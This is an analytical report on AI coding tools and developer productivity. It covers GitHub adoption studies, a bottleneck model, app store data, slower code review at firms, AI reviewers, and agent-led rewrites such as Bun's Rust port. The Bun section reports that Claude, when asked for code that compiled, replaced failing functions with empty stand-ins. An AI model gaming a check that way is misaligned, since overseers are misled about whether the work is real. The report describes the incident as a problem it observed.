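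Microsoft supplied confidential data on Copilot and GitHub Pro, and two of the three authors have done paid work for the company. Demirer and colleagues list the Mack Institute at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator as funders, and the working paper includes a notice that at least one author disclosed potentially relevant relationships. The results don't favor Microsoft's products in any obvious way, since Copilot's interactive agent has the smallest gain of the three and Anthropic's Claude Code the largest. Outsiders could repeat the analyses of Claude Code, Codex and Docker with public GitHub data, but would need Microsoft's records to check the results for completion, GitHub Pro and Copilot's interactive agent.

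## From code written to software released and used

Interactive agents raised the number of lines of code developers changed by 741%, but raised the number of releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline for code completion, where the gain fell from 228% for lines to 10% for releases.

| Change in weekly output, weeks 21–30 | Completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
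| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +25% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The tools' effects, added together as in the headline figure of 180% more commits, come to about 50% more projects worked on and about 30% more releases published. The 30% covers only completion and interactive agents. The researchers give no figure for autonomous agents because, as Eastwood explains, they can't release software themselves. Any indirect help from them would be counted under interactive agents.

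The 20% figure for interactive agents is an average of very different results. Releases rose by 38% among people who adopted Copilot's autonomous agent and by 29% among Claude Code adopters. Among Codex adopters they rose by 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about −8% to +9%, even though these developers changed 793% more lines outside the agent's pull requests. Releases rose gradually after adoption, while commits jumped immediately. Software takes time to ship, so a longer study might find a larger effect.

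### What the release figures count

For each week, the researchers count how many of the projects a developer contributed to in the latest 12 weeks published a release, no matter who on the project made it. A developer who joins more projects will therefore tend to score higher, even if no project releases more often. Since adopters of interactive agents worked on 25% more projects, this could account for much of the 20%. The count can also miss real gains, because a project that goes from one release a week to three still counts once, and one faster developer may hardly affect a large team's release schedule.

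The estimates at different stages also cover different people. Only about 12% of the adoptions in the interactive commit analysis appear in the release analysis, which requires a release before adoption. The developers in the release analysis are probably more active than the rest, and active developers gained less on every measure, so differences between the samples may explain some of the decline.

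The researchers split developers into tenths by their earlier activity, separately for each measure, so the top tenth for lines of code is not the same group as the top tenth for releases.

| Effect of interactive agents | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Most active tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | +220% | +14% | −3% |
| Commits | +91% | +25% | +12% |
| Pull requests opened | +86% | +26% | +9% |
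| Releases | +35% | +10% | −1% |

The very large gain in lines of code comes from people who had been changing relatively few. In the ninth decile of activity, the gain shrinks only between pull requests and releases, not between lines and pull requests. Only that last drop is therefore robust across the activity range, although the researchers describe the attenuation as a whole that way. The most active releasers matter most for the total supply of software because they presumably publish a large share of all releases. The 95% interval for the change in their releases runs from about −5% to +3%, so total releases may have risen by much less than 20%.

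Wordy code could also exaggerate the decline. Demirer and colleagues accept that it may inflate the counts of lines and files, but point out that it doesn't raise the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and the average gain shrinks across those stages too. They also argue that the objection doesn't apply to code completion, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. That argument is weaker, since a developer can easily accept a suggestion longer than what they would have typed.

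### Why agents add more pull requests than commits

Autonomous agents are an exception to the steady decline, with a gain of 72% for pull requests but only 34% for commits. The researchers attribute this to the agents opening pull requests themselves instead of just supplying more code for that stage.

How people and agents divide their work into commits and pull requests exaggerates the difference. Before adoption, users of autonomous agents averaged about 5.5 commits a week but only 0.6 pull requests, because developers often commit straight to a project without opening one. Copilot's agent made about three commits per pull request (2,084,472 commits in 694,407 pull requests). One such pull request would raise an average user's commits that week by 55% and pull requests by 167%. The count includes every pull request an agent opened, merged or not, so the 72% does not measure a gain in accepted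 work.

### A model of the bottleneck

To explain the attenuation, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of layers. The first is writing lines of code, and each later layer combines the output of the layer below with effort of its own. If a tool speeds up only the first layer and the effort at the others stays the same, each layer passes on only part of the gain:

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

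Here *A* is the factor by which the output of the layer below has grown, and *G* is the resulting growth factor for the next layer. θ measures how much a layer depends on what it receives from below, so a 1% increase in that supply raises the layer's output by about θ%. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more supply from below can make up for scarce effort at the layer itself. When σ is close to zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. When σ is above 1, much more code could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers.

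The researchers chose the values of θ and σ that best fit the results for completion, since completion helps only with writing code. They assumed that both values are the same at every layer and arrived at θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A 228% gain in lines means *A* = 3.28, so the growth factor for files is

$$\left[0.75 \times 3.28^{-3} + 0.25\right]^{-1/3} \approx 1.54$$

or a gain of 54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as *A* gives 1.30 for commits, and so on up to releases. The table compares these predictions with the observed gains. For interactive agents, the calculation starts from their own 741% gain in lines.

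| Layer | Completion, observed | Completion, model | Interactive agents, observed | Interactive agents, model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +25% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The fit for completion is good except at pull requests, but two adjustable numbers should be able to follow five points that mostly decline.

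With σ below 1, the model also limits what faster coding can achieve. As *A* grows without limit, *A*<sup>−3</sup> goes to zero and the growth factor for the next layer approaches 0.25<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.59. Unlimited code would therefore raise the number of files by at most 59% and, after the remaining layers, releases by 9.4%, barely more than the model's 9.1% for completion. By this account, the Copilot of 2022 had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster typing alone could bring. Gains at a later layer have a much larger effect. Doubling pull requests would raise releases by 25%, compared with 8% for doubling lines of code.

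The researchers calculated the ceiling by assuming that people put the same effort into the later layers as before. But a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing and releasing, which would raise the ceiling. The researchers acknowledge this simplification, which they made because the full problem has no neat solution.

### Agents above the ceiling

Interactive agents raised the number of files by 187%, more than three times the ceiling. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents act on more than the first layer. An interactive agent can edit many files at once, summarize changes and point reviewers to the relevant code, so it should also make files, commits and pull requests easier to produce.

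This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because almost any result from agents would fit the model if a gain above the prediction is taken to mean that agents help at that layer. A fairer test, which the paper doesn't report, is to start from the observed gain in pull requests, because the researchers assume that agents give no direct help with projects or releases. From a 65% gain in pull requests, the formula predicts 34% more projects and 21% more releases. The observed gains are 25% and 20%, so the model predicts releases well and projects less well. For Claude Code, it predicts gains of 49% in projects and 28% in releases, which almost exactly match the observed 49% and 29%. For Codex, the model fails, because it predicts a 21% gain in releases and the observed gain is zero.

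The results for Docker are another reason to doubt the model. Adopting this packaging system, which contains no AI, raised lines of code by 183%, files by 68%, commits by 23%, pull requests by 22%, projects by 4% and releases by 12%. The researchers say that tools without AI have much smaller effects than AI tools at every layer. That is true when Docker is compared with interactive agents, but Docker had larger effects than code completion on files, pull requests and releases. Starting from Docker's gain in lines, the formula predicts gains of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the later layers, not far from the measured gains.

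A model of faster code-writing shouldn't fit Docker adoption this well. Some of the drop in effect from lines of code to releases may therefore occur whenever people get busier, because lines of code vary far more from week to week than releases do and so respond most strongly to a burst of work. AI use among the Docker adopters could also explain part of the similarity between the Docker and AI results.

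The value of σ also depends heavily on lines of code, the least reliable of the six measures. σ is low because completion's gain falls so much in the first step, from 228% for lines to 51% for files, and wordy code would exaggerate that drop. If the calculation starts from files instead and σ equals 1, the formula becomes *G* = *A*<sup>θ</sup>. With θ = 0.7, it predicts gains of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% for commits, pull requests, projects and releases, against observed gains of 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. This fits about as well as the original model does from the same starting point, and with σ = 1 the gains have no upper limit. The results are good evidence that gains shrink before release, but they don't establish how scarce human effort is or where the limit lies.

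### Totals for the whole of GitHub

If these gains are real and widespread, they should be visible in GitHub's overall activity. Demirer and colleagues plotted merged pull requests and new public projects from 2019 to early 2026. Both grew roughly linearly until the end of 2024 and then accelerated. Merged pull requests accelerated more than new projects, as expected if the gains shrink at later stages of development. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of public commits, so agents were common enough to affect the totals.

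Growth was much faster later in 2026. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* reports that developers and their agents made 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September, 2.7 times GitHub's 2025 figure of 12.9 billion, and merged 1.3 billion pull requests, 2.4 times the 2025 figure of 538 million. Commits outgrew merges by a wider margin in September alone, when there were more than five times as many commits and nearly four times as many merges as a year earlier, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

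These totals are weak evidence of how much more each developer produced. The number of developers on GitHub grew from over 180 million to over 225 million in a year. Monthly commits rose from 2.9 billion in August to 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. People don't become two and a half times as productive in a month, so heavily automated projects probably account for much of the increase.

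GitHub's annual report for 2026 supports this explanation. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the report, about 55% of all commits since June came from new projects, and new projects with instruction files for agents had on average eight times as many commits as those without. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. Of the pull requests agents started, 90% were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. Agents' changes were therefore getting into projects, but none of these accounts gives the number of releases that followed.

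Commit totals from different GitHub statements can also be incompatible. Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who said in April that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that 2026 was on pace for 14 billion, which would be a fourteenfold increase. The 1 billion matches GitHub's 2025 *Octoverse* report, but the 2026 report puts the 2025 total at 12.9 billion, which would make the increase about 9%. The two totals must measure different things. Merged pull requests are a safer guide, since the 2025 report's average of 43.2 million a month comes to 518 million a year, close to the 538 million in the later report.

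### New apps and their users

App stores record when a program becomes available and roughly how many people use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop software). They used repeated snapshots because a current list would leave out apps that have since disappeared, making earlier years look less productive.

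| Store | New programs per month before agents | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025), down from over 120,000 in mid-2020 | About 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) |

Apple's store had the clearest increase, which accelerated in early 2026. Google Play's long decline stopped in 2025 and partly reversed, but Google removes many apps, which makes its figures harder to interpret. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before interactive agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for earlier AI tools to help build. SourceForge showed no acceleration, and the researchers suspect that its developers use less AI.

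Early use did not rise with the number of apps. The researchers totaled the use that each month's new programs attracted in their first three months, excluding programs from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung. They measured use by ratings on Apple's store, which doesn't publish download figures, and by installations on Google's and Chrome's. The total was about the same in 2025 as in 2024 on Apple's and Google's stores, and it continued to fall on Chrome's. The average new iPhone app therefore attracted fewer ratings than before.

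A larger share of new programs also had almost no users. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten installations rose from 18% to 31%, and Google Play had a smaller increase in apps with about 100 downloads or fewer.

The flat totals are good evidence against a surge in hit apps, at least in an app's first three months. They also count against many small audiences having added up to a large one, as other research suggests has happened with AI-written books on Amazon. The researchers also say the growing share of unused apps rules out better matching, in which people switch to apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps that attract users can rise even as their share falls. If monthly iPhone releases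 doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would still grow from 10,500 to 14,000. Some users could well have found a better app among the extra 3,500.

Supply-side factors could explain the flat totals. AI makes it easy to publish a working app, but developers still have to test it, polish it and learn what people want from it. Because publishing takes less effort, developers may also finish weaker projects that they wouldn't have bothered to finish before. In that case, the productivity gains keep shrinking after release, and tools that help with testing and design would help users more than tools that write code faster.

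Limited demand could produce the same result even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. People have limited time for apps, and search rankings and recommendations can feature only so many, so twice as many new apps may just divide the same attention. Counts of ratings and downloads can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also cover barely a year after interactive agents appeared, and an app may need several rounds of changes before it finds an audience. Some of the extra apps may exist to meet demand for AI features, rather than because AI made developers faster. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without being downloaded.

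## Review and verification work created by agents

Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases by the human effort that software still needs after someone has written the code. Much of that effort goes into checking. An agent saves a developer time on a task only if

$$P + C + qR < H$$

Here *P* is the time spent writing prompts, *C* is the time spent checking the result, *q* is the chance that the result is unusable, *R* is the time needed to redo unusable work, and *H* is the time the task would take by hand. Time spent waiting for the agent also counts on the left side, unless the developer does something useful in the meantime.

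Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes on prompts and 15 on checking, and one result in four is so bad that the developer starts again by hand. The expected time is 5 + 15 + 0.25 × 60 = 35 minutes. But a colleague also has to review the change. If review takes an average of 20 minutes without the agent and 45 with it, the team spends 80 minutes either way. The developer, who doesn't see the reviewer's extra 25 minutes, could still truthfully report working 1.7 times as fast.

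In METR's early 2025 trial, developers lost time on average when using AI tools, even without counting reviewers' hours. Later tools have probably improved the results for developers, which makes review time a more important part of the overall calculation.

### Slower review at 718 companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured both sides with data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million work events and 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code activity, meetings, use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and tasks in systems such as Jira, where teams record planned work.

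The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that had adopted a tool with those that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that this comparison is fair because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is plausible for delays of a few months, but a firm that starts the process a year early may differ in other ways. By the end, 95% of firms had adopted agents, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), so few firms without them remained for comparison. The data are therefore better evidence of what happens in the first months with agents than of their long-run effect.

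| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed issues and features | No significant change | No significant change |

These figures are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who never touched the tools.

A Jira issue closes once the finished code is in use, and an "epic" closes once a whole project or feature is complete. Neither the number of closed issues nor the number of closed epics rose significantly. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, so output clearly grew less than lines of code, but it could easily have risen by 5% or 10%. To check whether firms were putting more work into each issue, Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each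 one, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Reviews, however, became slower and more demanding. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Comments per pull request rose 35% (TechRadar's opening summary wrongly gives this as 49%), and the share of employees reviewing code rose 14%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

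If 23% more pull requests each stay open 49% longer, a firm will have about 83% more of them open at any moment (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). Pull requests spend most of that time waiting, so the extra three and a half days are not days of work. With 14% more people reviewing, each reviewer would handle only about 8% more pull requests, assuming the firm stayed the same size. Reviewers would also have the extra comments and second rounds to deal with.

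A longer wait doesn't by itself reduce output. If every change takes ten days to merge instead of seven, features arrive a few days later, but after that the firm completes as many each month as before. Slow review reduces output only if the queue keeps growing, developers abandon more changes, or review and rework take time away from other work. The rise in requested changes and in the number of reviewers makes the last quite likely.

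Chen and Stratton conclude that code review is the bottleneck for agents. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, one senior engineer they interviewed said there is only one bottleneck at a time, and faster coding moves it elsewhere. The evidence fits this explanation, but also others. Some of the extra pull requests may be small improvements that nobody had opened an issue for. The number of new features may also depend on how fast managers and designers decide what to build, in which case faster review wouldn't help much.

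Firms don't seem to have used the gain to cut staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after agents arrived, and they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

Automated checks can get overloaded too. CircleCI, which runs builds and tests for software teams, analyzed 28 million runs. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, the number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main branch fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A few heavy users of agents could account for most of the overall growth, so the 59% and the 7% may describe quite different teams. Still, the low success rate suggests that teams were submitting more code that wasn't ready.

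### Earlier results without a review problem

An earlier version of the same research, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, reported nothing as worrying about review. Jellyfish summarized the findings as faster coding with no apparent loss of quality. The earlier version also found no significant increase in the number of features shipped, and the later version likewise found no extra output.

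The tools are the most important difference. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, another post from the project, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from the start of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They measured productivity by the share of a worker's monthly tasks completed within ten days. The gains were larger for tasks that rely on coding and need little knowledge of the company, such as changing a user interface. The share of these tasks in engineers' work also rose by 1 percentage point from 54%, so the tools weren't freeing them for planning or strategy. Chen and Stratton warned at the time that agents such as Codex and Devin might have very different effects.

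Such agents were still rare. Slides from a 2025 conference talk, published by AI Engineer, show that 44% of companies had used a fully autonomous agent in the previous three months, mostly as an experiment, and that these agents accounted for less than 0.2% of pull requests. That count excludes agent work that a person committed, but such a small share could hardly have overloaded reviewers. The same talk reported more pull requests and a shorter time to merge.

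The sample and the method changed as well. The later version has 218 more firms and estimates separate effects for assistants and agents. It dates their adoption by combining direct records of AI use with GitHub activity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. Comparing the two versions therefore can't isolate the tools' effects. The later paper offers a better comparison, because it studies both kinds of tool in the same dataset and attributes only the agents' effects to a review bottleneck. But agents arrived later than assistants, when more firms were using automated reviewers that leave their own comments.

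### Who does the extra reviewing

Review work falls mostly on people who know the code well. Xu and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after Copilot arrived, long before agents were common, and found that less experienced contributors accounted for most of the increase in output. Experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

This can be true even though Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free Copilot shifted their activity towards coding. They measured the effect of giving maintainers the tool, while Xu and colleagues looked at projects in which everyone else could use it too. A maintainer could save time by using Copilot but spend even more time reviewing what other people wrote with it.

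Some maintainers now limit which pull requests they review. *the final bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't already trusted. This saves reviewers time, but it also shuts out strangers with good fixes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the load on each reviewer at one large company roughly doubled after AI adoption. Because the company didn't assign the tools at random, the researchers treat this as strong evidence of a link with AI but not as an exact estimate of its effect.

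Faros AI, which sells measurement tools to engineering departments, followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the median review time rose 441.5%, to more than five times its earlier length, while the average only about doubled. Both figures can be true of the same teams if a few very long reviews had always dominated the average, so the size of the reported slowdown depends heavily on which measure is used. Teams that moved quickly to heavy AI use may also have been changing in other ways.

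*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a different pattern in public GitHub projects, where the median agent pull request merged faster than the median human one in every month of the study. Early in the period, more than half of agent pull requests had no recorded review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the human rate of 14%.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agent pull requests merged slightly faster than human ones. Pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, but in the researchers' tests the overall differences in comments and merge time were negligible. Codex's pull requests merged fastest and drew the fewest comments, perhaps because people gave it smaller tasks.

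These findings are compatible with the 49% increase at companies because the GitHub studies compare agent pull requests with human ones from the same period, while Chen and Stratton compare all of a firm's pull requests before and after adoption. If agent pull requests fill the queue, human ones wait longer too, and a comparison between the two would miss that shared delay. The public studies also tend to count a change as human if a developer wrote it with an interactive agent and submitted it under their own name.

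A pull request can count as reviewed even if no person read the code. Vaughan (2026) cites research by Khazanchi and colleagues, who found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no human review. The low figure of 12% could still be right if it includes reviews by bots, or if practice had improved by early 2026.

### How much agent code is good enough to merge

GitHub reported that 90% of agent pull requests were merged within two weeks, which seems to conflict with METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the agent solutions that passed a benchmark. Agents improved between METR's test in March 2026 and GitHub's report that autumn, and the two figures also measure very different things.

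The merge rate counts a pull request as a success even if it took several rounds of correction by the agent or a person. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard a bad attempt before anyone sees a pull request. The merge rate is therefore closer to measuring how often a team eventually gets something it wants. A benchmark fixes the tasks in advance and grades what the agent hands in, so it is closer to measuring how much work remains after the agent stops.

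Merge rates also depend on when researchers measure them. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), which compares 1,130 agent pull requests with human ones, notes that its rates reflect each pull request's status on the day of the data snapshot and that some may merge later. It calculates merge times only for pull requests that merged, as any study must, so the average time to merge excludes any hours reviewers spent on changes that the project rejected.

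Newer benchmarks try to measure mergeability directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an agent's changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. This score can't be compared directly with METR's result to judge whether agents had improved, because METR started from solutions that had already passed the tests and drew its tasks from a much older benchmark.

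The effect of a 50% rejection rate depends on how long the rejected results take to fix. In the 60-minute example, if the developer had to redo the task by hand whenever a result was rejected, the expected time would rise from 35 minutes to 50. The agent would still save 10 minutes on average, but it would lose time if more than two-thirds of its results were rejected. If each rejected result needed only a 10-minute correction, such as adding a missing test, the expected time would fall to 25 minutes. Acceptance rates give a rough estimate of *q* but don't measure *R*, so they aren't enough to determine whether an agent saves time.

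### AI as the reviewer

AI can also review code. An automated reviewer responds within minutes and can read many changes at once, so it could shorten the review queue that agents lengthen. It could also avoid some of the social problems of human review, such as arguments over tone and newcomers leaving a project after harsh criticism. According to Infobae, Chen and Stratton think better AI code could eventually remove much of the bottleneck because it would need less human checking. They also recommend that firms invest in review capacity instead of simply producing more code.

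So far AI has taken over only part of code review. UA.News reports that by March 2026, 80% of the firms studied used some kind of AI review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments. News accounts also give a figure of 10.8% but disagree about what it measures. Infobae describes it as the share of pull requests in which AI reviewers took part, while *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* describes it as the share of reviews that AI reviewers carried out.

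These comments could explain most of the 35% rise in comments per pull request. If that figure includes comments by AI, and firms had almost none before adopting agents, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). The calculation is rough, because the 23.3% covers one month and the 35% averages the whole period after adoption. But it makes the number of comments poor evidence of extra human work. The longer time to merge and the larger share of staff reviewing are better evidence.

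At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, automated reviews came to outnumber human ones. Merge and revert rates held steady, which may suggest that nothing went badly wrong, but a reviewer that approved almost everything could also produce a steady merge rate, and a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. Vaughan notes the researchers' warning that once automation dominates, review statistics no longer reliably show the amount of human oversight. The load per reviewer doubled over the same period, so automation had not obviously relieved people.

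Jellyfish reports a more positive result from its own engineers. After they turned on Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, pull requests per developer more than doubled, and Jellyfish counted 39% fewer requests for changes and 20% fewer bugs per developer. It says the higher output was still there nine months later.

A review tool alone seems unlikely to double the amount of code developers write. Developers who used Bugbot made pull requests 82% smaller than those of developers who didn't. A developer who went from one pull request to two, each 82% smaller than the original, would produce only 36% as much code. This example shows why the number of pull requests can't support a claim of doubled output, but it doesn't estimate how much output changed, because Jellyfish's 82% compares different developers. Smaller changes also tend to attract fewer objections, whoever reviews them. Pull requests took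 longer to complete, which Jellyfish attributes to more of them competing for human reviewers' attention.

A Place for Mom, a company that built its Grace platform with agents from the start, passes changes through a ten-stage review by several agents. Over ten months, it merged 2,822 of 3,478 pull requests, or 81%, according to AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*. These figures are good evidence that a team can run such a process at high volume, but much weaker evidence that the process catches mistakes, because there is no comparison with human reviewers and the merge rate doesn't show how many bad changes got through.

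An AI reviewer might also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. If both misread what the user wanted, the reviewer could approve a well-tested solution to the wrong problem. Using a different model for review should help, but the two may still make many of the same mistakes. False alarms also take time, because somebody has to read each one before dismissing it.

Human review also teaches the team how its software works. Vaughan cites Storey's idea of "cognitive and intent debt", which builds up when a team produces code faster than it can understand it. An AI reviewer would not reduce this debt even if it caught every bug, and might add to it by removing one of the last reasons for a second person to read the code.

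To test AI review fairly, researchers would plant known bugs in a set of pull requests, then compare how many bugs human and AI reviewers found, how many false alarms each raised, and how long people needed to deal with the results. Merge rates and comment counts are much easier to collect, but they don't measure any of these things.

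## Large projects done by long-running agents in 2026

Human review is less of a bottleneck when a machine can check most of the result. In 2026 several companies gave agents whole projects of this kind, such as translating a large program into another programming language, and finished in days or months what they thought would otherwise have taken years. None of these projects had a control group, so any productivity gain calculated from them is only as reliable as the estimate of the effort needed without AI.

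### Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's product.

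Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated the other 1,400 or so, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak. One copy wrote each piece of code, two more looked for bugs in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasons for them. The first full draft didn't run, and the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.

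The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons. The suite is written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could run unchanged against the Rust version. Sumner merged the new code after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. Some agents disrupted each other's work by running Git commands in a shared folder. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner usually fixed these problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than editing the code. The tests also missed 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature worked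 for Bun's developers but failed for some users.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. One engineer using AI took 11 days, or about 1/33 of the estimated time and 1/100 of the estimated labour. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 per estimated engineer-year.

But the 11 days only run until Sumner merged the code, and work continued after that. Bun 1.4, the first Rust version, was still a preview on 8 July, although Claude Code had been using it since 17 June and Willison (2026) found the new version number inside his own copy. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous automated testing of Bun's parsers. If three engineers had done nothing else for the 55 days up to 8 July, the labour factor would fall from 100 to about 6. That assumption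 is deliberately harsh, since a port by hand would also have needed fixes after merging, but it shows how much the result depends on when the project is counted as finished.

Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that the careful work has barely begun. The new code has about 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust allows operations that its compiler can't check, and reviewing them could take much longer than the translation did. Sumner replies in effect that these blocks contain only 4% of the code, and that Bun will always need some of them because it relies on C and C++ libraries. The preview also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, so users got some benefit before the clean-up was complete.

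### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub used Copilot to rewrite in Rust the software that runs Copilot's agent sessions, tools and calls to AI models. The new version has 800,000 lines of Rust, according to Toub (2026) in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the project took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in AI costs. Jovanović explains that Stephen Toub drove the port while teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, although GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer".

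GitHub replaced the old TypeScript code piece by piece and kept publishing releases, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work went through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. That averages more than 6,000 lines of finished code per pull request. To read all 800,000 lines in 14.5 forty-hour weeks, one person would have to read about 1,400 lines an hour, and Jovanović says nobody read them all. Confidence in the new runtime therefore depends mainly on the tests and on how it performs in use.

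Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that the job would previously have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". In calendar time, the project was therefore 3.6 to 7.2 times as fast (52 or 104 weeks divided by 14.5). The gain in labour also depends on the number of people involved:

$$\text{labour factor} = \frac{\text{engineers without agents} \times \text{weeks without agents}}{\text{engineers with agents} \times 14.5}$$

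"A whole team" could mean almost any number of people, so the table covers three team sizes. The teammates' time also counts as labour, so the last column includes their help, assumed to equal the work of one more full-time engineer.

| Assumed team | Engineer-weeks without agents | Labour factor, Toub only | Labour factor, Toub plus one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 engineers | 156–312 | 11–22 | 5–11 |
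| 5 engineers | 260–520 | 18–36 | 9–18 |
| 10 engineers | 520–1,040 | 36–72 | 18–36 |

The same project can thus support any figure from 5 to 72. Even the lowest is far above the gains in the trials, so agents saved a lot of labour here unless the estimate is badly wrong. The AI bill doesn't change this, since it comes to less than $1,000 per engineer-week saved even with the smallest team, the shortest schedule and the extra engineer.

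### Proofs for 123 libraries

Tests can check only the cases somebody thought to include. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this method suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent can try again.

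Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project run with Theorem. In some cases Claude had to patch bugs it found before it could prove anything.

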